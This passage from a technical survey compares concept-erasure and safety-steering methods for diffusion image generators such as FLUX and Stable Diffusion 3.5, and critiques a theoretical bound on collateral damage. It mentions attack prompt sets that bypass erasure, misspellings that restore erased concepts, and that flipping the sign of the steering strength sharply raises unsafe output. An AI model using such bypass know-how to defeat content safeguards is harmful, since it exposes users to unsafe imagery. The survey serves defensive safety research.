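Nearly all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or the closely related 1.5, both released in 2022. The newest shared test framework, *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026), runs twelve methods through nine measures, but it also uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 by default, and its public leaderboard covers nudity. *eval-unlearn* leaves support for Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, which are also U-Net models from 2022 and 2023, to future work. *Mosaic* (2026) describes suppression in diffusion transformers as largely unexplored.

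The choice of targets also limits these comparisons. Komaei Koma and colleagues removed only nudity, which is also the focus of most tests of harmful content. Detailed measurements of collateral damage come mainly from removing harmless concepts such as cars, couches and cartoon characters. Nobody has yet measured the damage in equal detail for violence or self-harm, where the related concepts might include surgery, war photography and religious painting. *I-CARE* (Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas, 2026) still describes damage to related concepts as poorly characterised and inconsistently evaluated, and proposes common definitions for measuring it rather than another ranking.

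## Tests on newer transformer-based models

Newer models such as FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image are diffusion transformers, and they still produce a lot of harmful content. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on the full I2P set and checked every image with Q16 and NudeNet. The detectors flagged 25 per cent of images from FLUX.1 Dev, 42 per cent from Qwen-Image and 46 per cent from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Schramowski and colleagues had measured 39 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.4 using the same two detectors with somewhat different settings.

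### Why older methods may not carry over

UCE and MACE edit cross-attention matrices that receive only text, and FLUX has no such matrices. Its first, double-stream blocks follow the Stable Diffusion 3 design described earlier, with separate weights for text and image tokens. Its later, single-stream blocks process all the tokens with the same weights. After the first block, the text tokens carry information about the picture, and the image tokens carry some of the prompt's meaning. This mixing continues through many layers, so there is no single place in the network where an edit could remove "nude".

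FLUX's main text encoder is T5, a language model trained on whole sentences, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.4 used CLIP. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, searched T5's vocabulary for the words with vectors closest to "nude" and got "lean", "deer" and "girl". A method that finds dangerous words by comparing vectors will work poorly with neighbours like these. T5's output for a prompt is also about 18 times as large as CLIP's, so searching for leftover traces of a concept takes much more computation.

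Fan and colleagues also tried setting all attention to the target word to zero in FLUX. This worked on simple prompts, but a misspelling such as "Nikke" for "Nike" brought the concept back.

Concepts aren't spread evenly through these networks. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) reports that swapping the value vectors in FLUX's attention turns a cat into a dog, while swapping the keys changes little. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) describes an edit made only to CLIP, which FLUX uses alongside T5, that transfers to FLUX without further training. *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026) found that steering the early layers of Z-Image and a second transformer model completely destroyed the images, so its method steers only the second half of each network.

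### Weight edits on FLUX

Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, tested how well weight edits suppress nudity on FLUX.1 Dev. Their own edit trains a small add-on against a frozen copy of the model. At each training step, the frozen copy makes one prediction for the unsafe prompt and another for a harmless rewording. With $d_{\text{safe}}$ and $d_{\text{unsafe}}$ for the edited model's distances from these two predictions, training minimises

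$$\max\left(0,\;d_{\text{safe}}-\eta\,d_{\text{unsafe}}\right)$$

so the edited model moves towards the harmless picture and away from the unsafe one. The table gives unsafe rates on I2P's 931 nudity prompts, on Ring-A-Bell's attack prompts, and on plain requests such as "a photo of a naked person". EraseAnything is the predecessor of *EraseAnything++*, and EraseFlow is another edit for transformer models.

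| Edit | I2P, nudity | Ring-A-Bell | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 20.2% | 63.9% | 77% |
| UCE | 18.7% | 55.4% | 73% |
| ESD | 17.6% | 62.1% | 56% |
| EraseAnything | 17.7% | 48.4% | 42% |
| EraseFlow | 9.8% | 42.5% | 42% |
| GEM | 6.8% | 28.8% | 10% |

UCE and ESD removed most nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 but barely work on newer transformer-based models, even when the prompt asks for nudity in plain words. UCE can still remove a narrow target from FLUX, such as Albert Einstein or the cartoon alien Stitch, so its failure on nudity is probably due as much to the breadth of the concept as to the new architecture. ESD also removes these narrow targets, but it somewhat impairs related concepts.

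GEM suppresses far more, but it also changes harmless pictures more. Its FID against the unedited model's images is 8.20, compared with 2.47 for UCE and 4.12 for ESD. On plain requests such as "a photo of bloody gore", GEM removed gore completely and ESD left it in 4 per cent of images. But on a set of risky prompts that mention blood, GEM lowered the unsafe rate only from 84 to 51 per cent, and ESD to 74 per cent.

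### SafeDIG

Xue and colleagues assume that a harmful meaning develops as it passes through the network, so it matters where a steering method intervenes. The three candidate locations in their method, SafeDIG, are the text encoder, the double-stream blocks in the middle, and the single-stream blocks near the end.

It learns from pairs of prompts that differ only in the harmful part, such as a violent scene and a peaceful one with the same layout and style. At each place in the model, the program subtracts the activation for the harmful prompt from the activation for the safe one, then trains a sparse autoencoder on these differences. Training uses six of the seven I2P categories. To extend protection to the seventh, sexual content, the program keeps the encoder fixed and retrains only the decoder on a few examples. It uses a scoring formula to choose the place and one of two operations,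 Blend or Repel.

Blend pulls an activation $a$ part of the way towards the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat a$:

$$a'=(1-\beta)\,a+\beta\,\hat a$$

Repel first keeps only the features marked as harmful, decodes them into $\hat a_{\text{harm}}$, and pushes the activation away from the result:

$$a'=a-\gamma\left(\hat a_{\text{harm}}-a\right)$$

Suppose one number in the activation is 1.0. With $\beta=0.2$ and a reconstruction of 0.6, Blend gives 0.92. With $\gamma=0.2$ and a harmful reconstruction of 1.5, Repel gives 0.9. However, Repel also changes activations for harmless pictures. If no harmful feature is active and the reconstruction is close to zero, the formula enlarges the activation to about 1.2. SafeDIG limits the size of the change to stop pictures from collapsing.

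The design is also odd because the autoencoder learns from differences between two activations but receives ordinary activations during generation.

For the main test, Xue and colleagues generated ten images for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts and counted an image as unsafe if either detector flagged it. They report two rates. With $b_{i,k}=1$ when image $k$ of prompt $i$ is unsafe, and 0 otherwise, the rates for $N$ prompts and $K$ images per prompt are

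$$R_{\text{image}}=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}b_{i,k},\qquad R_{\text{prompt}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_k b_{i,k}$$

The per-image rate is the share of images that are unsafe, and the per-prompt rate is the share of prompts that produce at least one unsafe image in ten.

| Method | FLUX, per prompt | FLUX, per image | SD 3.5, per prompt | SD 3.5, per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
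| Unedited | 54.0% | 24.7% | 77.8% | 45.7% |
| SAFREE | 61.3% | 30.1% | 67.0% | 36.8% |
| SAeUron | 57.3% | 21.0% | 84.1% | 39.6% |
| ESD | 58.5% | 23.1% | 64.8% | 35.9% |
| EraseDiff | 53.8% | 23.7% | 75.3% | 45.1% |
| SafeDIG | 38.0% | 11.5% | 55.4% | 25.7% |

SafeDIG has the lowest rates on both models. It roughly halves the share of unsafe images, but more than a third of prompts on FLUX and more than half on Stable Diffusion 3.5 still produce at least one unsafe image.

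SAFREE made FLUX worse in all seven categories but helped on Stable Diffusion 3.5. One possible reason is that SAFREE decides which words to change by measuring distances between word vectors, and this works less well with the T5 text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3.5 supplements T5 with two CLIP encoders.

None of the four rival methods was built for diffusion transformers, so Xue and colleagues had to adapt them all. EraseDiff's results suggest that this adaptation can matter a great deal, since the method severely degraded Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the composition tests but changes almost nothing here. The comparison on sexual content was also uneven, because SafeDIG learned from a few sexual examples, while SAFREE's keyword list and the training data for the two weight-editing methods excluded that category.

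### Fewer unsafe images, more unsafe prompts

*SAeUron* (2025) introduced a steering method that suppresses selected features of a sparse autoencoder. The original version, applied to two cross-attention blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed a target art style 97 per cent of the time and left other styles recognisable 99 per cent of the time. The version adapted for FLUX lowered the per-image rate from 24.7 to 21.0 per cent but raised the per-prompt rate from 54.0 to 57.3 per cent.

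The two results can both be true, although they look contradictory. For example, suppose two prompts are used to generate ten images each. Before steering, the first prompt gives eight unsafe images and the second gives none. After steering, the first gives four and the second gives one. The number of unsafe images has fallen from eight to five out of 20, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe image has risen from one to two.

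SAeUron's figures show the same pattern. For every 100 prompts, the unedited FLUX produced about 247 unsafe images from 54 prompts, or 4.6 per affected prompt. With SAeUron, it produced about 210 from 57 prompts, or 3.7 per affected prompt. Steering reduced the number of unsafe images from the worst prompts, but a few prompts that had produced none began to produce them.

The per-image rate matters for a user who generates a single picture, while the per-prompt rate matters for one who keeps retrying until they get a harmful image. By the per-prompt rate, SAeUron made FLUX slightly less safe. Most papers on suppression report only one rate, often from a single image per prompt, which can't detect this kind of failure.

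### Where SafeDIG's gains come from

Xue and colleagues also tested parts of SafeDIG separately on FLUX:

| Version | Per prompt | Per image |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 54.0% | 24.7% |
| Steering at the text encoder | 56.0% | 20.5% |
| Steering at the double-stream blocks | 54.3% | 18.9% |
| Steering at the single-stream blocks | 60.1% | 24.4% |
| Routing without the autoencoder | 46.5% | 16.9% |
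| Full SafeDIG | 38.0% | 11.5% |

The middle of the network is the best of the three places to steer, as expected. But steering there does not change the per-prompt rate, and the version without an autoencoder does better on both measures.

That is hard to reconcile with the description of routing as a way to choose where and how to steer, since choosing where to steer has no effect without steering. An appendix describes a rule that compares each prompt with a list of safety concepts and then allows, "detoxes" or drops it. If the routing-only version used this rule, about half of SafeDIG's improvement could come from a prompt filter, and the evidence for steering would be weaker than it appears from the headline figures.

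The evidence on image quality is also incomplete, because Xue and colleagues report no FID or CLIP scores for full SafeDIG. They report these scores only for versions that steer at one fixed place, where FID was 1.4 for the text encoder, 6.4 for the double-stream blocks and 11.9 for the single-stream blocks. They also generated the FLUX pictures at only 256 by 256 pixels, far below the size people normally use.

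Attack prompts remained a problem. A version that steered the double-stream blocks lowered the per-image rate on MMA-Diffusion attacks only from 15.5 to 13.3 per cent, even after being adapted to those attacks.

### Steering Fields

A fixed steering vector pushes in the same direction at every step, whether the latent is still noise or already a recognisable person. *Steering Fields* (Facchiano, Lenssen and colleagues, 2026) instead recomputes the direction at each step from the current latent. It acts on the model's predicted velocity, so it doesn't require choosing a layer.

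At every step the model makes three predictions: $v_{\text{src}}$ for the user's prompt, $v_{\text{tar}}$ for a concept to encourage and $v_{\text{away}}$ for one to avoid. For nudity, the second comes from the average text vectors of 50 prompts about clothed people, and the third from 50 matching prompts about naked people. The program looks for a velocity $v$ that stays near the first two and far from the third, by minimising

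$$\lVert v-v_{\text{src}}\rVert^2+\mu\lVert v-v_{\text{tar}}\rVert^2-\lambda\lVert v-v_{\text{away}}\rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives a closed-form rule:

$$v^*=\frac{v_{\text{src}}+\mu\,v_{\text{tar}}-\lambda\,v_{\text{away}}}{1+\mu-\lambda}$$

On FLUX, Facchiano and colleagues set both $\mu$ and $\lambda$ to 0.3. The denominator is then 1, and the rule shrinks to

$$v^*=v_{\text{src}}+0.3\,(v_{\text{tar}}-v_{\text{away}})$$

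If one component of the velocity is 0.5 for the user's prompt, 0.2 for "clothed" and 0.6 for "naked", the steered value is 0.5 + 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.6) = 0.38. This steering rule is similar to combining a negative prompt with a positive one. It applies to every request, harmless or not, and needs three passes through a large network at each step instead of one.

The next table gives the share of images generated from two sets of attack prompts in which NudeNet detected nudity. It then gives scores for images generated from 1,000 harmless COCO captions. VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the prompt describes.

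| Model | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | CLIP score | VQAScore | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, unedited | 70.7% | 55.7% | 31 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| UCE | 72.3% | 56.1% | 31 | 0.89 | 38.31 |
| ESD | 41.9% | 31.0% | 30 | 0.86 | 47.62 |
| EraseAnything | 63.0% | 38.9% | 31 | 0.88 | 28.54 |
| Steering Fields | 37.3% | 24.4% | 31 | 0.89 | 34.16 |

UCE again fails to reduce nudity. Steering Fields reduces it somewhat more than ESD does and, unlike ESD, keeps both prompt-matching scores at the level of the unedited model. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Steering Fields lowers the nudity rate from 47.3 to 29.0 per cent on Ring-A-Bell and from 44.3 to 23.4 per cent on P4D, again with no loss on either score.

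The unedited model scores exactly zero in the FID column because Facchiano and colleagues compare each model's images with the unedited model's images, not with real photographs. A value of 34 therefore shows how much the images have changed, but doesn't directly measure whether they look worse. It can't be compared with the FIDs of 15 to 20 reported for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which use photographs as the reference.

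Facchiano and colleagues' figures can't be compared with Grebe and colleagues' either, even though both teams use the unedited model's images. For UCE, Grebe and colleagues measured 2.47 on 10,000 captions, while Facchiano and colleagues measured 38.31 on 1,000. The smaller sample probably explains much of the difference. The teams' results for ESD also differ. It hardly lowered the Ring-A-Bell rate in Grebe and colleagues' test but cut it by 29 points in Facchiano and colleagues'. There is no settled way to run ESD on a diffusion transformer, so each team in effect tests its own version.

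Recomputing the direction seems to help. Facchiano and colleagues built fixed steering vectors from the same 50 pairs of prompts and tried them at several strengths. At the best layer, raising the strength from 2 to 7 lowered the Ring-A-Bell rate from 65.0 to 41.8 per cent, while VQAScore fell from 0.88 to 0.87 and FID rose from 35.7 to 40.6. Steering Fields did better on all three measures.

Suppressing violence had worse side effects than suppressing nudity. On two sets of violent prompts, the unsafe rate fell from 80 to 55 per cent and from 65 to 34 per cent, but the CLIP score dropped from 31 to 28, and FID was 48.8, the highest of any method in that comparison. The good retention scores for nudity may therefore not extend to other harms. Facchiano and colleagues also chose their suppression strengths after a search over more than 80,000 images, and an operator would have to tune them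 again for each new concept.

### A safety direction borrowed from a language model

Most steering methods need unsafe examples for every model they protect. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) asked whether a steering direction learned once in a language model could be transferred to different image generators.

They gave a language model 1,000 pairs of prompts, each with a safe version $x_i^+$ and an unsafe version $x_i^-$. One pair might contrast a man lying still on a pavement with a bloodied corpse in the same spot. With $\bar h$ for the average of a prompt's token vectors, the safety direction is the average difference between the two versions:

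$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\bar h(x_i^+)-\bar h(x_i^-)\right]$$

The image generator's text encoder represents text differently from the model that supplied the direction, so Poppi and colleagues had to translate the direction. They ran 27,000 harmless texts through both models and fitted a map from one set of vectors to the other. They tried a rotation (which preserves angles as far as possible), a more flexible linear map and a small neural network. The program rescales the translated direction, multiplies it by the steering strength $\alpha$ and adds it to every token vector that leaves the text encoder. In FLUX, it changes only T5's output.

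The table shows results for a safety direction from Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The unsafe rate covers all seven I2P categories. The CLIP score and FID come from 5,000 harmless captions, and FID uses real images as the reference. In the random rows, an arbitrary direction replaces the safety direction.

| Model and strength | Direction | Unsafe rate | CLIP score | FID |
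|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev, $\alpha=0$ | None | 28.6% | 30.9 | 34.5 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, $\alpha=5$ | Random | 29.9% | 30.6 | 36.6 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, $\alpha=5$ | Linear map | 12.4% | 29.7 | 42.4 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, $\alpha=5$ | Rotation | 3.5% | 28.4 | 49.1 |
| Qwen-Image, $\alpha=0$ | None | 38.4% | 33.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen-Image, $\alpha=5$ | Random | 22.2% | 27.9 | 42.1 |
| Qwen-Image, $\alpha=5$ | Linear map | 17.1% | 31.9 | 33.9 |
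| Qwen-Image, $\alpha=5$ | Rotation | 8.7% | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| Z-Image-Turbo, $\alpha=0$ | None | 30.4% | 31.9 | 31.7 |
| Z-Image-Turbo, $\alpha=3$ | Random | 17.1% | 27.4 | 45.8 |
| Z-Image-Turbo, $\alpha=3$ | Linear map | 10.5% | 28.7 | 42.2 |
| Z-Image-Turbo, $\alpha=3$ | Rotation | 0.2% | 24.9 | 73.5 |

The direction transfers to FLUX.1 Dev through a linear map. A direction learned from unsafe prompts in FLUX's own text encoder gave an unsafe rate of 9.6 per cent, only about three percentage points lower than the mapped direction, and an FID of 43.5. The balance between safety and quality was best on FLUX.1 Schnell, a faster version of the model. The rotation cut its unsafe rate from 30.7 to 3.8 per cent, while the CLIP score fell from 31.9 to 30.8 and FID rose from 29.2 to 34.4.

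Z-Image-Turbo loses quality much faster. Even at the lower strength, the rotation lowers its CLIP score by seven points and more than doubles its FID. An unsafe rate of 0.2 per cent means little when the images match their prompts so much less closely. Poppi and colleagues tested strengths up to 7 on the other models but stopped at 4 on Z-Image-Turbo because it was so sensitive.

Random directions serve as a control for the linear map. A random push does nothing for safety on FLUX.1 Dev, but it removes a large part of the unsafe content on Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, apparently because it damages the images. The linear map still outperforms the random direction on all three measures, so it carries real information about safety. However, the random push alone achieves roughly two-thirds of the linear map's reduction in unsafe content on Z-Image-Turbo and three-quarters on Qwen-Image.

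Xue and colleagues found steering at the text encoder too weak and argued for intervening in the middle of the network. But Poppi and colleagues more than halved the per-image rate on FLUX.1 Dev by changing only the output of T5, a text encoder. Harmful meaning may spread through the whole transformer, but much of it still enters through the text, and a strong enough change to the encoder's output can keep a lot of it out.

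Steering can increase unsafe content as well as suppress it, and anyone who can run the code can switch from one to the other by reversing the sign of the steering strength. On Wan2.2, a video generator, a strength of 5 reduced the share of unsafe videos to about 7 per cent, while at a strength of −3 the share was about 75 per cent.

### How much unsafe output remains

With SafeDIG, 11.5 per cent of the images FLUX generates from ordinary user prompts are unsafe, or about 5,400 out of 47,030. The figure for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large is about 12,000. Poppi and colleagues' rotation lowers the rate on FLUX.1 Dev to 3.5 per cent but clearly worsens FID and prompt matching.

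Results on attack prompts vary more widely. On MMA-Diffusion, the linear map reduced FLUX.1 Dev's rate of unsafe images from 21.1 to 4.5 per cent. On Ring-A-Bell, nudity remained in 29 per cent of FLUX images after GEM and 37 per cent after Steering Fields. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, MACE and Concept Steerers left nudity in less than 5 per cent of images on average across four sets of hard prompts. The detectors and prompt selections differ, but these differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

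The real exposure could be even higher, because researchers created Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and P4D by attacking Stable Diffusion, so the prompts aren't tuned to FLUX's weaknesses. Grebe and colleagues list attacks on the edited transformer itself as future work. They also want tests on harmless prompts close to the target concept, such as a surfer on a beach, who should appear in ordinary swimwear without extra clothes.

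## Theory: why overlapping concepts limit clean removal

In most of the tests so far, an edit did more damage to concepts close to its target than to unrelated ones. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) argues that no algorithm can fully avoid this, because related concepts share space inside the model. In the paper's running example, which is an edit meant to remove horses, a prompt about a jockey at a racetrack still produces a horse after a weak edit, and an edit strong enough to prevent that also ruins the model's images of donkeys. The paper offers a mathematical lower bound on the damage and an experiment with 13 methods. The experiment is good evidence of a trade-off, but the proof has gaps, some of which matter for harmful content.

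### Activation regions and overlap

Wang and colleagues examine the activations of one cross-attention layer in the middle of Stable Diffusion 1.4's U-Net, at step 25 of 50. They average the layer's output over all image positions, which gives one vector $\Phi(p)$ for each prompt $p$. A concept's activation region $\mathcal{R}_c$ is the set of these vectors for all prompts whose images show the concept.

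They then widen each region to include every point within a distance $\rho$ of it. For a target concept $u$, the overlap coefficient is the share of its widened region that other concepts also cover:

$$\kappa=\frac{\mathrm{vol}\left(\mathcal{R}_u^{(\rho)}\cap\bigcup_{c\neq u}\mathcal{R}_c^{(\rho)}\right)}{\mathrm{vol}\left(\mathcal{R}_u^{(\rho)}\right)}$$

A value of 0 means that the target has its region to itself, and 1 means that other concepts cover all of it.

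Nobody can compute such volumes in a space with this many dimensions, so the researchers estimate $\kappa$ from samples. They use 50 prompt templates, changing only the concept's name, and count how many of the target's vectors lie close to a vector from a neighbouring concept. Two vectors are "close" if they are no further apart than two typical vectors for the target. The estimates are 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle. "Mare" alone covers 78 per cent of the samples for horse, while each of castle's six neighbours, which include fortress and palace, covers only 5 to 12 per cent of the samples for castle.

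Two further definitions describe what an edit achieves. Removal is robust with leakage $\varepsilon$ if the edited model's chance of drawing the target is at most $\varepsilon$ for every prompt, including prompts that never name it. (This $\varepsilon$ is a probability and has nothing to do with the noise in earlier formulas.) The preservation error $\gamma$ limits how far the edit moves the vectors for prompts about other concepts, on average. With a hat for the edited model,

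$$\mathbb{E}_p\left[\lVert\hat\Phi(p)-\Phi(p)\rVert\right]<\gamma$$

### The bound and its proof

The first assumption is smoothness. Let $g(p)$ be the chance that the picture for prompt $p$ shows the target. A small movement of the activation can change this chance only a little:

$$\left|\hat g(p)-g(p)\right|\le L\,\lVert\hat\Phi(p)-\Phi(p)\rVert$$

The constant $L$ measures how sensitive the picture is to the activation. The second assumption is that successful removal moves every activation in the target's region by at least some minimum distance $\Delta>0$:

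$$\lVert\hat\Phi(p)-\Phi(p)\rVert\ge\Delta\quad\text{whenever }\Phi(p)\in\mathcal{R}_u$$

From these, Wang and colleagues derive their bound:

$$\gamma\ge\frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

The proof starts with a prompt for a horse. The model generates a horse with probability 1 before the edit and at most $\varepsilon$ afterwards, a drop of at least $1-\varepsilon$. By smoothness, the edit must have moved the activation by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$.

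A share $\kappa$ of the horse region also belongs to other concepts, so any of their prompts that land there have to move just as far. If a share $\kappa$ of all the other prompts land there, the average movement, and therefore $\gamma$, is at least $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)/L$.

Perfect removal with perfect preservation is therefore impossible whenever $\kappa$ is above zero. Stricter removal also raises the minimum damage to preserved concepts. For example, cutting the leakage from 0.5 to 0.05 nearly doubles that minimum.

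### Checking the bound against measurements

With $L=0.0033$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the floor is about 256 for dog (0.89 × 0.95 / 0.0033) and about 78 for castle. The table compares these floors with how far STEREO, the most aggressive edit in the experiment, moved the activations of neighbouring concepts.

| Target | $\kappa$ | Floor | Measured movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.89 | 256 | 257.0 |
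| Bear | 0.82 | 236 | 240.9 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 233 | 233.4 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 222 | 234.2 |
| Castle | 0.27 | 78 | 75.9 |

The totals were certain to match roughly, because this value of $L$ comes from the same measurements. Wang and colleagues calculated which $L$ would put each concept exactly on the bound. The measurements can still show whether one $L$ fits every concept. It did for STEREO, with values between 0.0032 and 0.0035. For four other fine-tuned edits, the values varied by 24 to 57 per cent.

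Four of the five targets have nearly the same $\kappa$, so this test depends heavily on castle. The theorem also needs $\kappa$ and the movements to be measured at the same layer, but the $\kappa$ values come from the middle layer and the movements from a later one. At the later layer, $\kappa$ is 0.76 for dog, 0.91 for bear, 0.61 for horse, 0.36 for cat and 0.39 for castle. Recalculating with these values gives an $L$ of about 0.0015 for cat and 0.0049 for castle, so $L$ is no longer the same across concepts. Wang and colleagues say they rely only on the ranking of concepts at the later layer, which is similar to the ranking at the middle layer (rank correlation 0.80), but this is a much weaker claim than a shared $L$.

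### Thirteen methods on the same targets

The main experiment doesn't depend on $L$. For each of the five targets, Wang and colleagues wrote prompts that name the target, prompts that name its neighbours, prompts that name unrelated things such as a cactus, and indirect prompts. The indirect prompts never name the target but use words that often appear with it in image captions, such as "saddle" and "polo" for horse, or "moat" and "drawbridge" for castle. A CLIP classifier then gave each generated image one of 65 labels.

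Suppression is the share of pictures from direct prompts that the classifier does not label as the target. Neighbour preservation is the edited model's accuracy on neighbours divided by the original model's. The table averages both over the five targets. Three of the methods are new here. CPE trains small gates in the attention layers, TRUST fine-tunes only the neurons most associated with the target, and SEOT adjusts the prompt's text vectors during generation.

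| Method | Suppression | Neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|
| STEREO | 99.8% | 18.0% |
| SLD max | 99.6% | 58.8% |
| CPE | 99.6% | 71.9% |
| TRUST | 94.2% | 76.4% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6% |

None of the 13 methods averaged both above 90 per cent on suppressing the target concept and above 80 per cent on preserving neighbouring concepts. Twelve of them kept more than 85 per cent of their accuracy on unrelated concepts, so the damage is concentrated near the target.

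The unedited model produced the target concept for 59 per cent of indirect prompts. SLD cut this to 0.5 per cent, STEREO to 3.5, UCE to 10.5 and SEOT to only 24.5. SLD and SEOT are both steering methods, so steering can fall at either end of the trade-off.

The choice of method still matters a great deal. CPE suppresses the target as well as STEREO does on direct prompts and preserves four times as many neighbouring concepts, so most of STEREO's damage must be avoidable, at least for prompts that name the target.

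More overlap meant more damage for the two edits trained against adversarial prompts. Neighbour preservation fell with each increase in $\kappa$, from 32 per cent for castle to 2 per cent for dog with STEREO, and from 83 to 63 per cent with AdvUnlearn. ESD did not follow this order, with its best result on dog, at 94 per cent, and its worst on bear, at 58 per cent. The researchers later tested four methods on snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car, with $\kappa$ rising from 0.37 to 0.83. Average preservation fell in the predicted order, but only from 65 to 59 per cent.

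A few results do clear both thresholds, namely those of SEOT and AdvUnlearn on castle and ESD on snake. Castle and snake are the targets with the lowest $\kappa$, and Wang and colleagues suggest estimating $\kappa$ before an edit to see whether clean removal is realistic.

### SDXL and FLUX

The tests on other models are much smaller. On SDXL, ESD preserved 91 per cent of neighbours for cat ($\kappa$ = 0.65), 85 per cent for castle (0.72) and 77 per cent for dog (0.92), so preservation again fell as $\kappa$ rose. But suppression was 99 per cent for cat and 91 per cent for castle, so both met the two thresholds despite substantial overlap. Castle's $\kappa$ also rose from 0.27 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.72 on SDXL, and even within the older model it is 0.77 at step 10. A developer would need to estimate $\kappa$ for each model, and no fixed value separates easy targets from hard ones.

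On FLUX, ESD preserved only 36 to 41 per cent of neighbours for dog, cat and castle, but more than 95 per cent of unrelated concepts. On the older model, it preserved 94 per cent of dog's neighbours at nearly the same level of suppression. Overlap may be the cause of the damage on FLUX, but the measurements can't confirm it, because the estimate of $\kappa$ in the joint attention layers is close to 1 even for an airplane and a teapot. In FLUX's text encoder, T5, the estimate is 0 for all five targets.

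### Gaps in the proof

The proof relies on a third assumption, stated only in the appendix, that at least a share $\kappa$ of the prompts about other concepts fall in the overlap. But $\kappa$ is the share of the *target's* region that other concepts cover, which is a different quantity. For horse, the assumption would mean that at least 81 per cent of prompts about other concepts, including castles and violins, fall inside the horse region.

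The experiment's vocabulary shows how unlikely that is. Horse has seven neighbours among the 64 other labels. If all the prompts about those seven, and no others, landed in the horse region, the share would be 11 per cent and the floor would be about a seventh of the stated one.

Averaging over neighbours alone would help, but a small region can still lie entirely inside a large one. Suppose nude pictures occupy one corner of the region for pictures of people. Then $\kappa$ for nudity is 1, but few ordinary prompts about people land in that corner, so an edit confined to it would disturb very little.

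The proof also has a gap for neighbouring concepts that don't contain the target, such as donkeys when the target is horses. Smoothness requires a prompt's activation to move by at least $(g(p)-\varepsilon)/L$. This minimum is large for a horse prompt, where $g(p)$ is 1, but the activation need not move for a donkey prompt that never produces a horse, where $g(p)$ is 0. The proof includes donkeys by extending the minimum movement to the widened horse region "by continuity", but neither assumption limits how quickly the movement may shrink outside the original region.

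The argument is much firmer for neighbours that do contain the target, and the experiment has many of them. Dog's five neighbours are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever. A model that can't draw dogs shouldn't be able to draw labradors, so STEREO's 2 per cent is arguably the correct result. The scores don't reflect this because the classifier gives each picture a single label. An edit that made the model draw a labrador for every dog prompt would get full marks for both suppression and preservation. Among horse's neighbours, only the donkey, zebra and mule are different animals, and the donkey covers the largest share of the horse samples, at 41 per cent.

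Overlap at one layer also doesn't rule out separating two concepts elsewhere. Averaging over image positions discards information: a picture with signals (1, 0) and (0, 1) at two positions has the same average as one with (0.5, 0.5) at both. By the same estimate, dog and puppy overlap heavily in the U-Net but are completely separate in T5. The selective steering of Tan and colleagues is applied only when the target is detected in the partly generated picture, so it could leave a donkey unchanged even if donkey and horse overlap heavily in the middle layer. Wang and colleagues accept that one layer doesn't determine the picture, and let $L$ account for the rest of the network. This keeps the inequality formally valid but makes $L$ hard to interpret.

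The bound concerns how far activations move, and a moved activation doesn't necessarily produce a worse picture. Smoothness limits how much change a given movement can cause, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum change. ESD and STEREO moved the activations of concepts near "dog" almost equally far, by 235 and 257, but ESD preserved 94 per cent of those concepts and STEREO preserved 2 per cent.

The experiment shows that current methods tend to damage related concepts when they remove one, and that the methods that best resist indirect prompts usually do more damage. The theorem doesn't prove that removing one concept, such as horses, must damage a related one, such as donkeys.

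### Methods that claim clean removal

Several teams have published methods that they say avoid most of this damage. Their results conflict with the trade-off less than their titles suggest, mainly because they use a weaker standard for removal. Wang and colleagues require that no prompt bring the target concept back, while these teams mostly test prompts that name it.

Zhang and colleagues prove that UCE can change protected concepts, and their proof also gives a minimum for that change without any assumptions about images. If a protected vector overlaps with the target by at least $\lambda$, on a scale that accounts for the whole list, UCE moves it at least $\lambda$ times as far as the target. For example, a protected vector with an overlap of 0.3 moves at least 30 per cent as far as the target.

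Their double-projection edit avoids this by changing only directions that no protected vector uses. On FLUX, they apply it to the text encoders' embedding layers, where word order and context have not yet altered the vectors. Across ten object classes, accuracy on the erased class fell from 90.6 to 1.0 per cent, while the other classes lost 0.6 points. With UCE, accuracy on the erased class fell to 23.9 per cent and the other classes lost 2.2 points. The double-projection results are excellent, but the classes include a church, a golf ball and a garbage truck, which have little in common. The edit also cannot remove a target that can be written entirely as a combination of protected concepts, because no direction remains for it to change.

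*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* goes further in separating a target from its relatives. It describes CARE, a steering method that acts on the value vectors in cross-attention. With $t$ for the target's value vector and the rows of $B$ for the vectors of $M$ concepts to keep, CARE removes the component of each value vector along

$$d=\left(\tfrac{1}{M}B^{\top}B+sI\right)^{-1}t$$

The inverse shrinks $t$ in directions that the kept concepts use heavily, and the setting $s$ controls how much.

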